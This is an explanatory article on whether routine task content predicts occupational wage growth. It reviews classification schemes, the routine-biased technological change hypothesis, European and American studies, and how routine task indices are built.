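# Task content and wage growth by occupation: what pay trends reveal about automation

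## Occupations, tasks and the inference from pay to automation

Occupational wage growth is the change over time in the average hourly wage of the people in an occupation. Researchers usually adjust the wage for inflation and take its logarithm. Economists and sociologists compare wage growth across occupations to learn how machines and software have changed the demand for different kinds of work. They reason that if computers take over the rule-following parts of clerical and factory work, employers need fewer people, and pay in those occupations should fall behind pay elsewhere. Employment in such occupations has shrunk substantially in industrialised countries over the past four decades, but their pay has not consistently fallen. In *Expertise*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2025) describe this as a longstanding puzzle.

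A weak link between pay and routine work could mean that automation mattered less than many economists think, or that average pay is a poor way to detect it. To tell which, we need to know how statistical offices define an occupation and what the wage comparison measures.

### Jobs, occupations and tasks

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international scheme for classifying occupations (ISCO). The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. ISCO groups occupations by the level and specialisation of the skills they require, in four layers of increasing detail. Bookkeepers, for instance, fall under clerical support workers (4), then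 numerical and material recording clerks (43), then numerical clerks (431), and finally the unit group of accounting and bookkeeping clerks (4311). Accountants are classified as professionals, under code 2411.

The United States has its own scheme, the Standard Occupational Classification. Its 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups, and a revision for 2028 is under way. According to *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, a guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the scheme classifies jobs mainly by the work people perform, though sometimes also by skills, education or training. A "coronary care unit staff nurse" is therefore classified as a registered nurse. Someone whose work spans two occupations is generally placed in the one that requires more skill, so a manager who also sells usually counts as a sales manager.

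An occupation's average wage covers many jobs that differ in their details, and how accurately those jobs are assigned to occupations depends on the survey. In business surveys, employers describe the duties, and coders can often ask them follow-up questions. Household surveys collect only a very brief description, usually with no follow-up. But they are the main source on the schooling, age and sex of the people in each occupation, so researchers who study these characteristics have to accept less accurate occupation codes.

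Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Workers apply their skills to tasks in return for wages. The distinction matters because the tasks done by people with a given skill change as machines and other workers take over some tasks and new ones appear. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may replace labour in some of them while helping workers with others. In Autor's example of airline gate agents, check-in machines take over assigning seats and printing boarding passes, while computers help the agents quickly find a passenger another flight and issue a new ticket.

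### Routine, abstract and manual tasks

Most current work on tasks and automation follows *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which defines a task as routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Some routine tasks are manual, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, and some are cognitive, such as reconciling a bank statement. Non-routine tasks are of two very different kinds. Abstract tasks require problem solving, creativity or persuasion. Non-routine manual tasks, which economists often shorten to "manual tasks", require physical adaptability, visual recognition or unscripted conversation.

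| Occupation | ISCO code | Main type of task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 4311 | Routine (cognitive) | Recording transactions |
| Machine operators | 81 | Routine (manual) | Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line |
| Managers | 1 | Abstract | Planning, directing resources |
| Cleaners in offices and hotels | 9112 | Manual (non-routine) | Mopping floors |

Mopping counts as non-routine here, although it is routine in the everyday sense of being repetitive, because it takes eyesight and constant adjustment to the surroundings, which have been hard to automate. Official classifications are also a poor guide to which jobs are routine. ISCO places clerks and machine operators far apart, but Autor points out that they have much in common because both make extensive use of routine tasks.

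Employers do not automate every routine task, because workers are sometimes cheaper. Nissan, in Autor's example, used robots extensively to build cars in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where the same robots were available but wages were about a tenth as high. What machines can do also changes. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Machines now do both, largely by learning from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, so "routine" and "automatable" no longer cover quite the same tasks.

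### Routine-biased technological change

The older explanation of rising wage inequality is skill-biased technological change, the view that new technology raises demand for educated workers in general. Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call its standard form the canonical model. In this model, technology makes either high-skilled or low-skilled workers more productive, but machines do not take over any of their tasks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks at work* that technology favouring the skilled therefore always raises the real wages of the low-skilled too, even while it widens the gap between them. Pay for Americans without college degrees has fallen in ways that this account would not predict, according to *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, a summary of a later survey by Autor from the think tank Equitable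 Growth.

Autor and colleagues objected that the term "skill-biased" only labelled a correlation between firms' adoption of computers and their employment of more educated workers. It didn't explain what computers do that makes educated workers more valuable. Their answer became the hypothesis of routine-biased technological change. According to this hypothesis, computers and machines replace labour in routine tasks, which lowers demand for the workers who do them, and make problem solving and complex communication more productive. Schooling then matters only through the tasks people do, so software may reduce demand for a bookkeeper with a good secondary education without affecting the work of a less educated cleaner.

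A small model shows where the expectation about pay comes from. Autor and colleagues write output Q as

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C enter as a sum because, in the model, a computer is a perfect substitute for a worker in routine tasks. Employers will therefore pay no more for a unit of routine labour than for the computer capital that does the same work, and the routine wage equals the price of that capital. If computers become 10 per cent cheaper, the routine wage falls by 10 per cent. The non-routine wage rises, because plentiful routine input makes non-routine labour more productive. For every 1 per cent fall in the price of computers, the ratio of the non-routine to the routine wage goes up by about 1/β per cent, or 2 per cent if β is one half. Workers who were close to indifferent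 between the two kinds of task then move to non-routine ones. Routine labour shrinks, although the total amount of routine work goes up, since computers more than fill the gap.

The "routine wage" in this model is the price of a fixed amount of routine work, whereas wage surveys record the average pay of whoever holds the jobs.

The model also implies that industries with a lot of routine work should buy more computers as the price falls, and the data fit this prediction. Autor and colleagues ranked 140 US industries by computer use in 1997. They estimated that an industry whose routine share of tasks was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked 19 percentile points higher in computer use.

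Routine tasks are common in middle-paid occupations, so economists use the hypothesis to explain job polarisation, in which employment grows in high-paid and low-paid occupations at the expense of the middle. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, documented this polarisation across 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. In their model, much of it results from routine-biased technological change and offshoring, the movement of tasks to workers abroad. The European record is disputed. Sostero (2025), in *Job tasks in the EU*, cites research that found several patterns, including an upgrading of the occupational structure.

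### Employment, occupational pay and inequality

Job polarisation concerns employment, but it is easy to move from it to claims about pay. An occupation's employment share is the fraction of all workers who hold jobs in it, and its average pay is the average hourly wage of those workers. Inequality among all workers is the spread of wages across the economy, which depends on employment shares and on pay gaps both between and within occupations.

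An occupation's pay and its share of employment can change separately. Suppose everyone in an economy is a cleaner earning 10 dollars an hour, a bookkeeper earning 20 or a manager earning 40. If bookkeepers fall from 50 to 30 per cent of workers, and cleaners and managers each rise from 25 to 35 per cent, wages across the economy become more unequal even though no occupation's pay has changed. Bookkeepers' pay could equally fall by a tenth without anyone changing jobs.

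Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, whose approach Autor reviews, predict that when the market value of an occupation's main tasks falls, both the average wage and wage inequality within the occupation fall. Inequality falls because a faster worker's extra output is worth less.

The best-known early evidence for the routine hypothesis concerned employment. Autor and colleagues matched occupational descriptions from the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to census and survey data, and expressed each occupation's tasks as percentiles of the 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 percentile points and the average for routine manual tasks fell by 4.3. The average for non-routine analytic tasks rose by 6.8 points, and the average for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. These large shifts in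 what Americans did at work don't show what happened to pay in the occupations that shrank.

### The basic regression

To study pay, researchers fit a line across occupations:

change in log wage of occupation j = a + b × task intensity of j + error

Task intensity is a score for each occupation. Many studies use an index of routine task intensity (RTI), which rises with the amount of routine work in an occupation relative to non-routine work.

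The coefficient b is the difference in wage growth associated with one more unit of task intensity. Suppose one unit of the index is one standard deviation and b is −0.05 over a decade. If one occupation is a standard deviation more routine than another, the line predicts that its wage grew by about 5 percentage points less over those ten years, though its pay may still have risen. The intercept a is the predicted growth for an occupation with a score of zero, and the error term captures everything else that affected the occupation's pay, such as a new union contract or a shortage of trainees.

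Because b compares occupations with one another, it misses any change that affects them all equally. If computers raised everybody's wages by 10 per cent, a would rise and b would stay the same. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about their regressions across groups of workers, where the constant absorbs the gains from higher productivity. Technology could therefore have raised routine workers' real pay even if b is strongly negative.

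Reading a clearly negative b as evidence that automation lowered demand for routine work, or a b near zero as evidence that it did little, requires the following five assumptions.

1. The index measures automatable work. A high score for bookkeepers has to reflect tasks that the machines of the period could perform, and not tedium or low status.
2. The occupation's tasks stay the same. A score describes bookkeeping at one date, while the wage change may cover decades, so bookkeepers at the end of the period must still be doing the work that earned them the score.
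3. Average pay tracks the price of the occupation's labour. Economists call what an occupation pays for a fixed amount of skill its skill price. The average wage is a good stand-in only if the people in the occupation are about as skilled at the end as they were at the start.
4. Lower demand shows up in pay. When employers want fewer bookkeepers, wages have to give way at least in part, instead of the whole adjustment coming through hiring and departures.
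5. Automation lowers the value of the work that remains. Once software records the transactions, somebody still has to resolve the discrepancies, and an hour of that work must be worth less than an hour of the old mixture.

Even if all five premises held, the occupation might be the wrong unit to compare. Autor describes a technology that makes highly skilled workers more productive at every task. They take over some of the tasks that middle-skilled workers used to do. Relative pay for those tasks then rises because more productive people now perform them, while the relative pay of the workers who lost them falls. A regression across occupations could detect the higher pay for those tasks without showing that the workers who used to do them now earn relatively less.

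Automation may also lower pay in occupations where no tasks have been automated, because displaced workers compete for jobs there. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. In their study of US wages from 1980 to 2016, they follow workers by group instead of by occupation, using 500 groups defined by education, gender, age, race and whether people are native or foreign-born.

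## What occupation-level studies find about task content and pay

Daniel Oesch, a sociologist at the University of Lausanne, has documented how the mix of occupations in Western Europe changed after 1990. His studies clearly show that routine employment shrank, but contain much less about pay in routine occupations. Most of the evidence on pay comes from other researchers, who mainly used German and American data. They found clear pay losses for routine work in some periods and groups of occupations, but none in others.

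### Employment and income in Oesch's studies

Oesch and Rodríguez Menés (2011), in *Upgrading or polarization?*, compared changes in employment in Britain, Germany, Spain and Switzerland between about 1990 and 2008. They used national labour force surveys, and a household panel for Germany, with 120 to 171 occupations per country. They ranked the occupations by median hourly earnings, divided the ranking into five groups that each held about a fifth of employment at the start, and measured which groups grew. They used earnings only to rank the occupations, and they state that their focus is employment, not wages.

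Employment grew most in the best-paid quintile in all four countries. Oesch and Rodríguez Menés also sorted the occupations by their main type of task at the start of the period to see what part technology might have played.

| Country | Routine occupations: change in employment share (%) | Non-routine service and manual (%) | Non-routine analytical and interactive (%) | Correlation of wage and employment growth across pay quintiles |
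|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −33 | +12 | +27 | 0.85 |
| Germany | −29 | −7 | +36 | 0.57 |
| Spain | −41 | +31 | +41 | −0.23 |
| Switzerland | −32 | −2 | +41 | 0.73 |

The changes in employment are relative, so −33 for Britain means that routine occupations' share of employment fell by a third. Low-paid service and manual work grew only in Britain and Spain, so the paper describes the general pattern as upgrading, with polarisation in some countries.

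A better-educated workforce could account for part of this shift. The study calculates how employment would have changed if only the age and education of the workforce had changed. In Britain, Germany and Switzerland, the middle quintile, which contains many clerks, shrank by 2 to 3 percentage points more than this calculation predicted. Employers seem to have wanted less of this work, not just found fewer people willing to do it.

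When employers want more of some kind of work, both employment and pay should rise, but when more people become available to do it, employment should rise and pay should fall. Oesch and Rodríguez Menés therefore compared the change in each quintile's median real wage with the change in its employment. Pay and employment moved together in Britain, Switzerland and, less closely, Germany, and they conclude that shifts in demand were central in these three countries. In Spain, wages in the two lowest quintiles rose relative to the middle while their share of employment fell.

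These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on only five points, one for each quintile. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and even the British figure falls short. The paper warns that its surveys measure employment much better than earnings, especially in Spain, where the samples with wage data were small. It also notes that Britain introduced a minimum wage in 1999, which could have raised pay at the bottom without any change in demand.

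The quintiles also group occupations by pay, not by task. Secretaries and plumbers, for instance, are both in the middle quintile. Real wages in that quintile fell in Switzerland, as the routine hypothesis predicts, but the figure doesn't show whether secretaries lost more than plumbers. The article doesn't regress wage growth on task content or report wage growth for the three task groups in the table.

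Oesch (2013), in *Occupational Change in Europe*, extended the comparison to Denmark and covered the two decades between the fall of the Berlin Wall and the recession of 2008. In all five countries, employment grew much more among professionals and managers than among production workers, office clerks or low-skilled service workers. The result held whether he ranked jobs by median earnings or by education. Britain, and to a smaller extent Switzerland, lost more jobs in the middle of the ranking than at the bottom. Oesch studied changes in employment, and considered wage floors and wage inequality as possible reasons why some countries created more low-paid service jobs than others. The chapter plan in the introduction includes no analysis of wage growth by task.

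Oesch and Piccitto (2019), in *The Polarization Myth*, also measured employment, in Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom between 1992 and 2015. They ranked jobs in four ways, by earnings, education, prestige and job satisfaction, so that the result would not depend on earnings alone. Employment grew most in the better jobs and least in the worse ones. This is evidence against a hollowed-out job structure, but it does not show how pay changed within occupations.

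*The Myth of the Middle Class Squeeze* (Moawad and Oesch, 2024) compares income growth by class in France, Germany, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The longest series, for the United States, runs from 1978 to 2018. The paper measures households' disposable income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for inflation and household size, and assigns households to four classes, mainly by occupation and education. In the United States, income grew by 0.2 per cent a year for low-skilled working-class households, 0.3 per cent for the skilled working class, 1.1 per cent for the middle class and 1.5 per cent for the upper-middle class. The German figures, in the same order, were 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 per cent. In the United Kingdom, income grew fastest for low-skilled working-class households, at 1 per cent a year, though the class differences there disappear when the paper counts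 only income from work.

The American and German figures do not clearly show that automation held down routine pay, because the classes combine jobs with different types of tasks. The skilled working class contains most secretaries, who do a lot of routine work, and service and sales workers, who do much less. The low-skilled working class includes both machine operators and cleaners. A household's income from work also depends on how many of its members have jobs and how many hours they work, as well as on their hourly pay.

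None of the selected publications in Oesch's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) has a title about wage growth by task content. The closest is an article by Murphy and Oesch (2016) on how an occupation's wages change as more women enter it. Oesch is therefore a good source for the decline of routine employment in Europe, but not for the claim that task content only weakly predicts wage growth.

### Five kinds of task in Germany, 1979 to 2012

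German data come closer to that question, because six large surveys between 1979 and 2012 asked people which activities they did at work. Pikos and Thomsen (2015), in *Tasks, Employment and Wages*, sorted these activities into five groups: routine manual, routine cognitive, non-routine manual, abstract analytic (such as research and planning) and abstract interactive (such as negotiating and teaching). Their sample covers West German employees outside the public sector, with 20,436 people in 1979 and 8,711 in 2012.

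| Type of task | Employment, 1979–1999 (%) | Real hourly wage, 1979–1999 (%) | Employment, 1999–2012 (%) | Real hourly wage, 1999–2012 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | −53 | +37 | +39 | −3 |
| Routine cognitive | −32 | +36 | +27 | +2 |
| Non-routine manual | +112 | +35 | −32 | +4 |
| Non-routine interactive | +69 | +36 | −13 | +8 |
| Non-routine analytic | +43 | +22 | −10 | +3 |

Between 1979 and 1999, employment in routine manual tasks fell by half, while pay for them grew faster than pay for any other type of task. Pay for analytic tasks grew the slowest, even though demand for them rose. After 1999, routine employment recovered, but routine manual pay fell slightly in real terms and routine cognitive pay rose less than pay for any of the non-routine types. In both periods, someone judging by wages alone would have been wrong about which tasks were disappearing.

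Changes in the questionnaire may explain part of the swing in employment. The 1979 survey listed 88 activities, but the 1999 survey listed only 13, of which just one was clearly routine. The 1999 figures also changed noticeably depending on how Pikos and Thomsen classified the German verb *überwachen*, which can mean guarding a place or monitoring a machine. Jobs also became more mixed. In 1979 more than 60 per cent of people did tasks from only one of the five groups, and by 2012 only about 15 per cent did. The average wages for the five groups therefore increasingly cover the same people, which brings the averages closer together.

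Pikos and Thomsen then grouped their respondents by occupation and estimated an equation of this form:

log wage of occupation o in year t = β × tasks + γ × controls + α_o + error

The term α_o is a constant for each occupation that absorbs every lasting difference between, say, bookkeepers and cleaners, so β depends on how each occupation changed over time. For example, β indicates how much bookkeepers' pay tends to change when the share of them who do routine manual tasks rises by 10 percentage points. This differs slightly from the basic regression, which tests whether occupations that were routine to begin with had slower wage growth.

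From 1979 to 1999, the two kinds of routine task had opposite associations with wages. A 10-point rise in the share of an occupation's members doing routine manual tasks was associated with wages 1.0 per cent lower, or 1.4 per cent lower with controls for the traits of workers and their employers. Both estimates are statistically significant. The same rise in routine cognitive tasks was associated with wages 1.2 per cent higher, or 0.9 per cent higher with all the controls, though the second estimate is only marginally significant. The routine hypothesis predicts losses for both. In an index that adds the two together, the gain for office work would partly offset the penalty for factory work.

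For 1999 to 2012, the five task measures together have no statistically significant relation to wages, with or without controls, but the estimates are much less precise than those for the earlier period. With controls for workers' traits, a 10-point rise in routine manual tasks was associated with 0.2 per cent higher wages, with a margin of error from about 1.3 per cent lower to 1.7 per cent higher. The comparable estimate for the earlier period, 1.2 per cent lower wages, lies inside that range. The penalty may have disappeared after 1999, or it may have persisted but gone undetected in the smaller sample.

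Without controls, all five types of task were associated with higher wages over the whole period from 1979 to 2012. This result is suspicious, because not every task can pay better than the rest. The equation has no term for the year of the survey. Real wages rose over these decades and people also reported more kinds of task, so the estimate for any task that became more common could reflect the general growth in wages. With controls for workers' schooling and other personal traits, the positive estimates shrink and the five measures are no longer jointly significant.

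The results also depend on how researchers measure tasks. Pikos and Thomsen first recorded only whether a person did any activity in a group. When they counted how many of the group's activities the person did, analytic tasks were associated with lower wages between 1979 and 1999, although the hypothesis predicts that demand for them grew.

In the same surveys, among people with similar personal traits and employers, those who did routine manual tasks earned about 9 per cent less than others in 1979, 2 per cent less in 1999 and 10 per cent less in 2012. Those who did routine cognitive tasks earned 4 to 7 per cent more than others in every survey. These figures show little sign that computers steadily reduced the value of routine office work in Germany.

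Pikos and Thomsen think that strong unions kept German wages from polarising before 1999, and that the unions' decline afterwards allowed slight polarisation. They don't test this explanation, since their regressions include no measure of union strength.

### Wage polarisation in the United States

The American debate is mostly about wage polarisation, in which pay grows faster at the top and bottom of the skill distribution than in the middle. Autor and Dorn (2013) documented it with census data from 1980 onwards. According to Pikos and Thomsen's summary, employment and wages both polarised, and the upturn at the lower end came from service occupations. Local labour markets with more routine work adopted more computers, and more people without a college education took service jobs there.

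This supports the routine hypothesis more directly than the German figures do, because pay and employment moved in the same direction. But neither result estimates the coefficient b in the basic regression, because the U-shaped curve shows wage growth for occupations ranked by skill, not by task, and the local comparison is between places. Part of the U-shape also comes from gains in service jobs at the bottom, so it doesn't reflect only a loss for routine work.

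In other countries, employment polarised but wages did not. According to Pikos and Thomsen's review, Green and Sand (2014) found that employment in Canada polarised in the 1980s and 1990s. They found only some wage polarisation, in Ontario after 2005, and attributed it to a resource boom rather than technology. They concluded that the United States seems to be the only country where wages polarised in the 1990s.

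Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, also doubted that occupational change explains American wages, mainly because of the timing. High-wage occupations, which include managers and professionals, made up 20.9 per cent of US employment in 1959, 25.2 per cent in 1979 and 34.0 per cent in 2007, while the share in middle-wage occupations fell. According to a summary by CEPR, one of the two think tanks behind the paper, wages grew rapidly for nearly everyone during the first decades of this shift, but more slowly and much more unequally from the 1980s. Employment kept shifting in much the same way throughout, so the shift can't by itself explain why wage growth changed.

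The other think tank, the Economic Policy Institute, makes the same point in its summary by comparing individual decades. The occupational mix shifted upwards both in decades when wage inequality rose and in decades when it fell, and median wages rose in some decades and fell in others. Low-wage occupations remained below 15 per cent of employment from the 1950s on, although they became more important in the 2000s. Earlier studies of employment polarisation had all relied on the ten-yearly census, so Mishel and colleagues also looked for it in the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of work and wages, and found only weak evidence.

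The timing argument works well against the claim that the changing mix of occupations alone made wages more unequal. It is less decisive about routine pay, because the same shift in demand can affect wages differently in different decades, for instance if the number of graduates grows quickly in one and slowly in another. The argument also concerns wages across the whole economy, so it doesn't show whether pay in routine occupations fell behind. "Weak" here means that two long trends don't match, not that a coefficient is small.

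Autor later partly accepted this view. In a passage that Mishel quotes in EPI's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, Autor held that computers had strongly contributed to polarised employment but would not generally polarise wages, except in tight labour markets. When jobs are scarce, people who lose clerical or factory work compete for the service jobs that are growing, which holds down pay there. If so, the hypothesis no longer predicts U-shaped wage growth in every period, and it could be correct about employment even when occupational wages show little effect.

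### Clear penalties in some routine occupations

Several studies do find that pay for routine work fell behind, usually after separating occupations that other studies group together. Bachmann, Demir and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Within-Occupation Task Changes in Wage Development*, combined German task surveys with administrative records of workers' jobs and pay over 25 years. Among occupations that were routine at the start, they distinguished those that stayed relatively routine from those that became less so. Workers in the first group suffered substantial wage penalties, while wages in the second group held steady or rose.

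Fitting a single line to all the initially routine occupations would average the two groups together and show little trend. This may be one reason the German evidence looks so mixed.

Heluo and Fabel (2024), in *Job computerization, occupational employment and wages*, divided occupations by education. In the United States, Germany and Japan, a higher risk of computerisation was associated with relative wage losses in occupations that require little formal education or training. The relation between changes in wages and changes in employment differed by country, broadly in line with national employment institutions. An average over all occupations could easily hide the wage losses, because it mixes occupations that need little training with those that need a lot. Risk of computerisation concerns what computers might do in an occupation, which is not quite the same as the occupation's routine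 content.

The size of any penalty may also depend on how wages are set. In *Automation and occupational wage trends*, Parolin uses data on 15 OECD countries and the 50 US states from the 1980s onwards to examine how collective bargaining and union coverage affect the relative wage growth of automatable occupations.

In *Job Polarization, Task Prices and the Distribution of Task Returns*, Cavaglia and Etheridge followed individual workers in Britain and Germany. They grouped occupations by their main task and estimated the skill price of each group. These prices grew faster where employment shares grew faster, as expected if demand had shifted, but the pattern disappeared when they used the wages people were actually paid. Oesch and Rodríguez Menés did find wages and employment moving together in the same two countries, though only across five broad pay groups. If Cavaglia and Etheridge are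 right, the average wage is a poor measure of the price of an occupation's labour, and a weak link between average pay and tasks does not necessarily mean that demand stayed the same.

### Pay differences within occupations

Even a clear penalty for routine occupations may explain only a little of what happened to wages overall, because people in the same occupation earn very different amounts. Economists often measure inequality by the variance of log wages, which they can split exactly into two parts:

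total variance = Σ s_j (m_j − m)² + Σ s_j v_j

Here s_j is occupation j's share of workers, m_j is its average log wage, m is the average log wage of all workers, and v_j is the variance of log wages within occupation j. The first sum measures inequality between occupations, and the second measures inequality within them. The basic regression uses only changes in m_j, so it doesn't measure changes in the second sum.

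In the earlier example, a quarter of workers are cleaners earning 10 dollars an hour, half are bookkeepers earning 20 and a quarter are managers earning 40. If these are now typical wages, and log wages in each occupation have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of log wages is 0.24 between occupations and 0.25 within them, so each accounts for about half of the total.

If pay falls by 10 per cent for bookkeepers, who are half the workforce, total variance rises by only about 0.6 per cent. Bookkeepers are in the middle of the pay range, so the fall takes them further from managers but closer to cleaners. If instead the standard deviation within each occupation rises by 10 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.55, total variance rises by about 11 per cent, while average log wages in each occupation stay the same. A large routine penalty can therefore leave inequality almost unchanged, and inequality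 can rise a lot without any routine penalty.

Longmuir, Schroder and Targa (2021), who studied 35 countries, argue that research on job polarisation compares average wages by occupation and so overlooks the possibility that polarisation also changes inequality within occupational groups. Accounting software, for example, might raise the pay of bookkeepers who can sort out unusual cases and lower the pay of those who mainly entered records. The average could stay the same even though the software had a large effect on both groups' pay.

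In the German surveys, Pikos and Thomsen found that the five types of task alone explained between 7 and 13 per cent of the variance in individual log wages, depending on the year. Most of the differences in pay were therefore among people who reported the same types of task. Adding personal traits and employer characteristics raised the share explained to between 28 and 48 per cent. Detailed occupational titles would explain more than the task types alone, because they contain more information than five yes-or-no answers.

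The surveys measure how pay varies at one date, which leaves open whether tasks explain much of the growth in that variation. According to Pikos and Thomsen's review, Antonczyk and colleagues (2009) used the 1999 and 2006 surveys to test whether tasks could explain the rise in wage inequality among German men, and concluded that they could not.

Differences between occupations did matter in Sweden, though. In *Understanding occupational wage growth*, Adermon, Ek and colleagues (2026) estimated how each occupation's wage premium changed there between 1996 and 2013, while allowing pay to rise with age at a different rate in each occupation. The premium is the part of pay that comes from the occupation rather than from the people who work in it. Premiums grew at very different rates, which substantially increased inequality between occupations. Changes in who worked in each occupation offset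 part of that increase, so average wages alone would have understated how much the premiums diverged.

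## Measuring how routine an occupation is

Every estimate of a routine penalty depends on the scores researchers assign to occupations, and for some very large occupations the scores differ between indices. In the index most economists use, office clerks are the most routine occupation. Haslberger's (2021) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Technological Change and Labour Market Institutions and Their Effect on Employment, Wages, and Inequality*, builds a different index from European workers' own answers, in which clerks fall just below the middle. Clerks hold about 9 per cent of the jobs in the ten countries whose employment the thesis tracks, so rescoring this one group can noticeably change the slope of the line relating wage growth to routine work.

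### The index and its variants

The common version of routine task intensity comes from Autor and Dorn's study of American wage polarisation. It combines three scores for each occupation:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Because the formula subtracts the other tasks, an occupation with a lot of both routine and abstract work scores near the middle.

Other researchers start from standardised scores, which give the number of standard deviations by which an occupation lies above or below the average. These scores can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the variant subtracts them directly:

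RTI = z(routine) − z(manual) − z(abstract)

The two versions can rank occupations differently. The scores in this table are invented. They run from 1 to 10, and each type of task has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 across all occupations.

| Occupation (invented scores) | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Log index | Standardised index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
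| Machine operators | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 4.0 |

For bookkeepers, the log index is ln 6 − ln 1 − ln 4 = 0.41, and the standardised index is 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.0. For machine operators, the log index is ln 8 − ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.29, and the standardised index is 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 4.0. Bookkeepers are therefore more routine on the log index, and machine operators on the standardised one. Logarithms depend on ratios, so the log index gives a lot of weight to the fact that machine operators do three times as much manual work as bookkeepers. In the standardised index, that gap counts no more than the two-point gaps in routine and abstract work. If machine operators' pay fell behind bookkeepers' pay, a line plotting pay growth against routineness for these two occupations would slope upwards with the log index and downwards with the standardised one.

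Haslberger's index is the average of five standardised survey answers about routine work, with nothing subtracted. It therefore measures how common routine work is in an occupation, regardless of what else people in that occupation do.

### Experts' ratings and workers' answers

Autor and Dorn took their scores from the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which expert coders rated American occupations. Their routine score averages two ratings, one for finger dexterity and one for work that must meet precise limits, tolerances and standards. Haslberger doubts that finger dexterity has much to do with routine work, since musicians and artisans need a lot of it.

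The Dictionary's successor is O*NET, an American database of about 1,000 occupations. *Tasks and Skills in European Labour Markets* (Górka, Hardy and colleagues, 2017) explains that analysts rate the skills and abilities each occupation needs, while job holders or experts rate its activities and working conditions. The main alternatives are surveys in which workers report what they do.

| Source | Who describes the work | What the routine score is made of |
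|---|---|---|
| *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (US) | Expert coders | Finger dexterity; meeting precise limits and standards |
| O*NET (US) | Analysts, job holders and other experts | Repeating tasks, exactness, structured work; pace set by equipment, controlling machines, repetitive motions |
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | Repetitive movements, short repeated tasks, monotony, precise quality standards |
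| PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills | Workers | Choice over the order, method, speed and hours of work; reading instructions |
| BIBB surveys (Germany) | Workers | Whether people do particular activities from a list |

The BIBB surveys, named after Germany's federal institute for vocational training, are the ones that Pikos and Thomsen used.

Surveys have the advantage of recording differences between people in the same occupation. Haslberger also cites Spitz-Oener's finding that experts tend to underestimate how much an occupation's tasks have changed. But workers may understand the same question differently or compare themselves with different people, so a cleaner and a surgeon who both report "complex tasks" may not mean the same thing.

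A survey can also produce scores that hardly measure routine work. Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020), in *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*, built a routine index from the five PIAAC questions in the table, using interviews from 2011 and 2012. Professionals have an average score of 0.14, machine operators −0.20 and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, −0.22. Professionals therefore score as more routine than machine operators, the reverse of what the routine hypothesis assumes. The question about reading instructions may be partly responsible, because professionals read a lot at work.

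### Repetitive work and codifiable work

Haslberger points out that economists' definitions of routine work combine codifiability (whether the work follows explicit rules) with repetition. The two often go together, but not always, and only codifiability matters for the first premise. Sorting ripe fruit by touch involves repeating the same movement thousands of times, but the judgement required is hard to program. Calculating the tax on an unusual inheritance follows explicit rules, even though it may come up only once.

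Haslberger criticises the older index for neglecting repetition, but four of the five questions in the new index are about repetitive work. They ask about repetitive hand or arm movements, tasks lasting less than one minute, tasks lasting less than ten minutes, and monotony. Only the fifth, whether the job involves meeting precise quality standards, represents codifiability, and its correlation with the rest of the index is just 0.15. It correlates slightly more strongly with the questions in Haslberger's second index, which measures complexity by computer use, complex tasks, unforeseen problems and learning new things. Precise quality standards are reported by 88 per cent of craft workers and 72 per cent of professionals.

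This emphasis on repetition helps explain why cleaners and labourers get higher routine scores than clerks. Monotonous tasks are more common in elementary occupations (59 per cent of workers) than among clerks (47 per cent). However, a cleaner's mopping was hard to automate even though it is repetitive.

Clerks' scores also depend on when the data were collected. The Dictionary describes clerical work in 1977, whereas Haslberger's data come from 2000 to 2015, when computers had already taken over some of that work. For a study of pay since about 1980, the older score may better indicate how much clerical work was left to automate, even if it doesn't describe clerks' work accurately today.

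Across all occupations, the rank correlation between Haslberger's index and Autor and Dorn's is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. A straight line fitted to the two sets of scores accounts for only about 35 per cent of the variation. Haslberger's index is much closer, at 0.94, to one that Fernández-Macías and Hurley (2017) built from the same European survey. Whether an index uses American ratings or European survey answers therefore matters more than which survey questions it uses.

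Haslberger also calculated separate scores for each survey year. Between 2000 and 2015, routine scores moved in no consistent direction and most of the changes were not statistically significant, while complexity rose significantly in 19 of 26 occupations.

### American scores and converted codes

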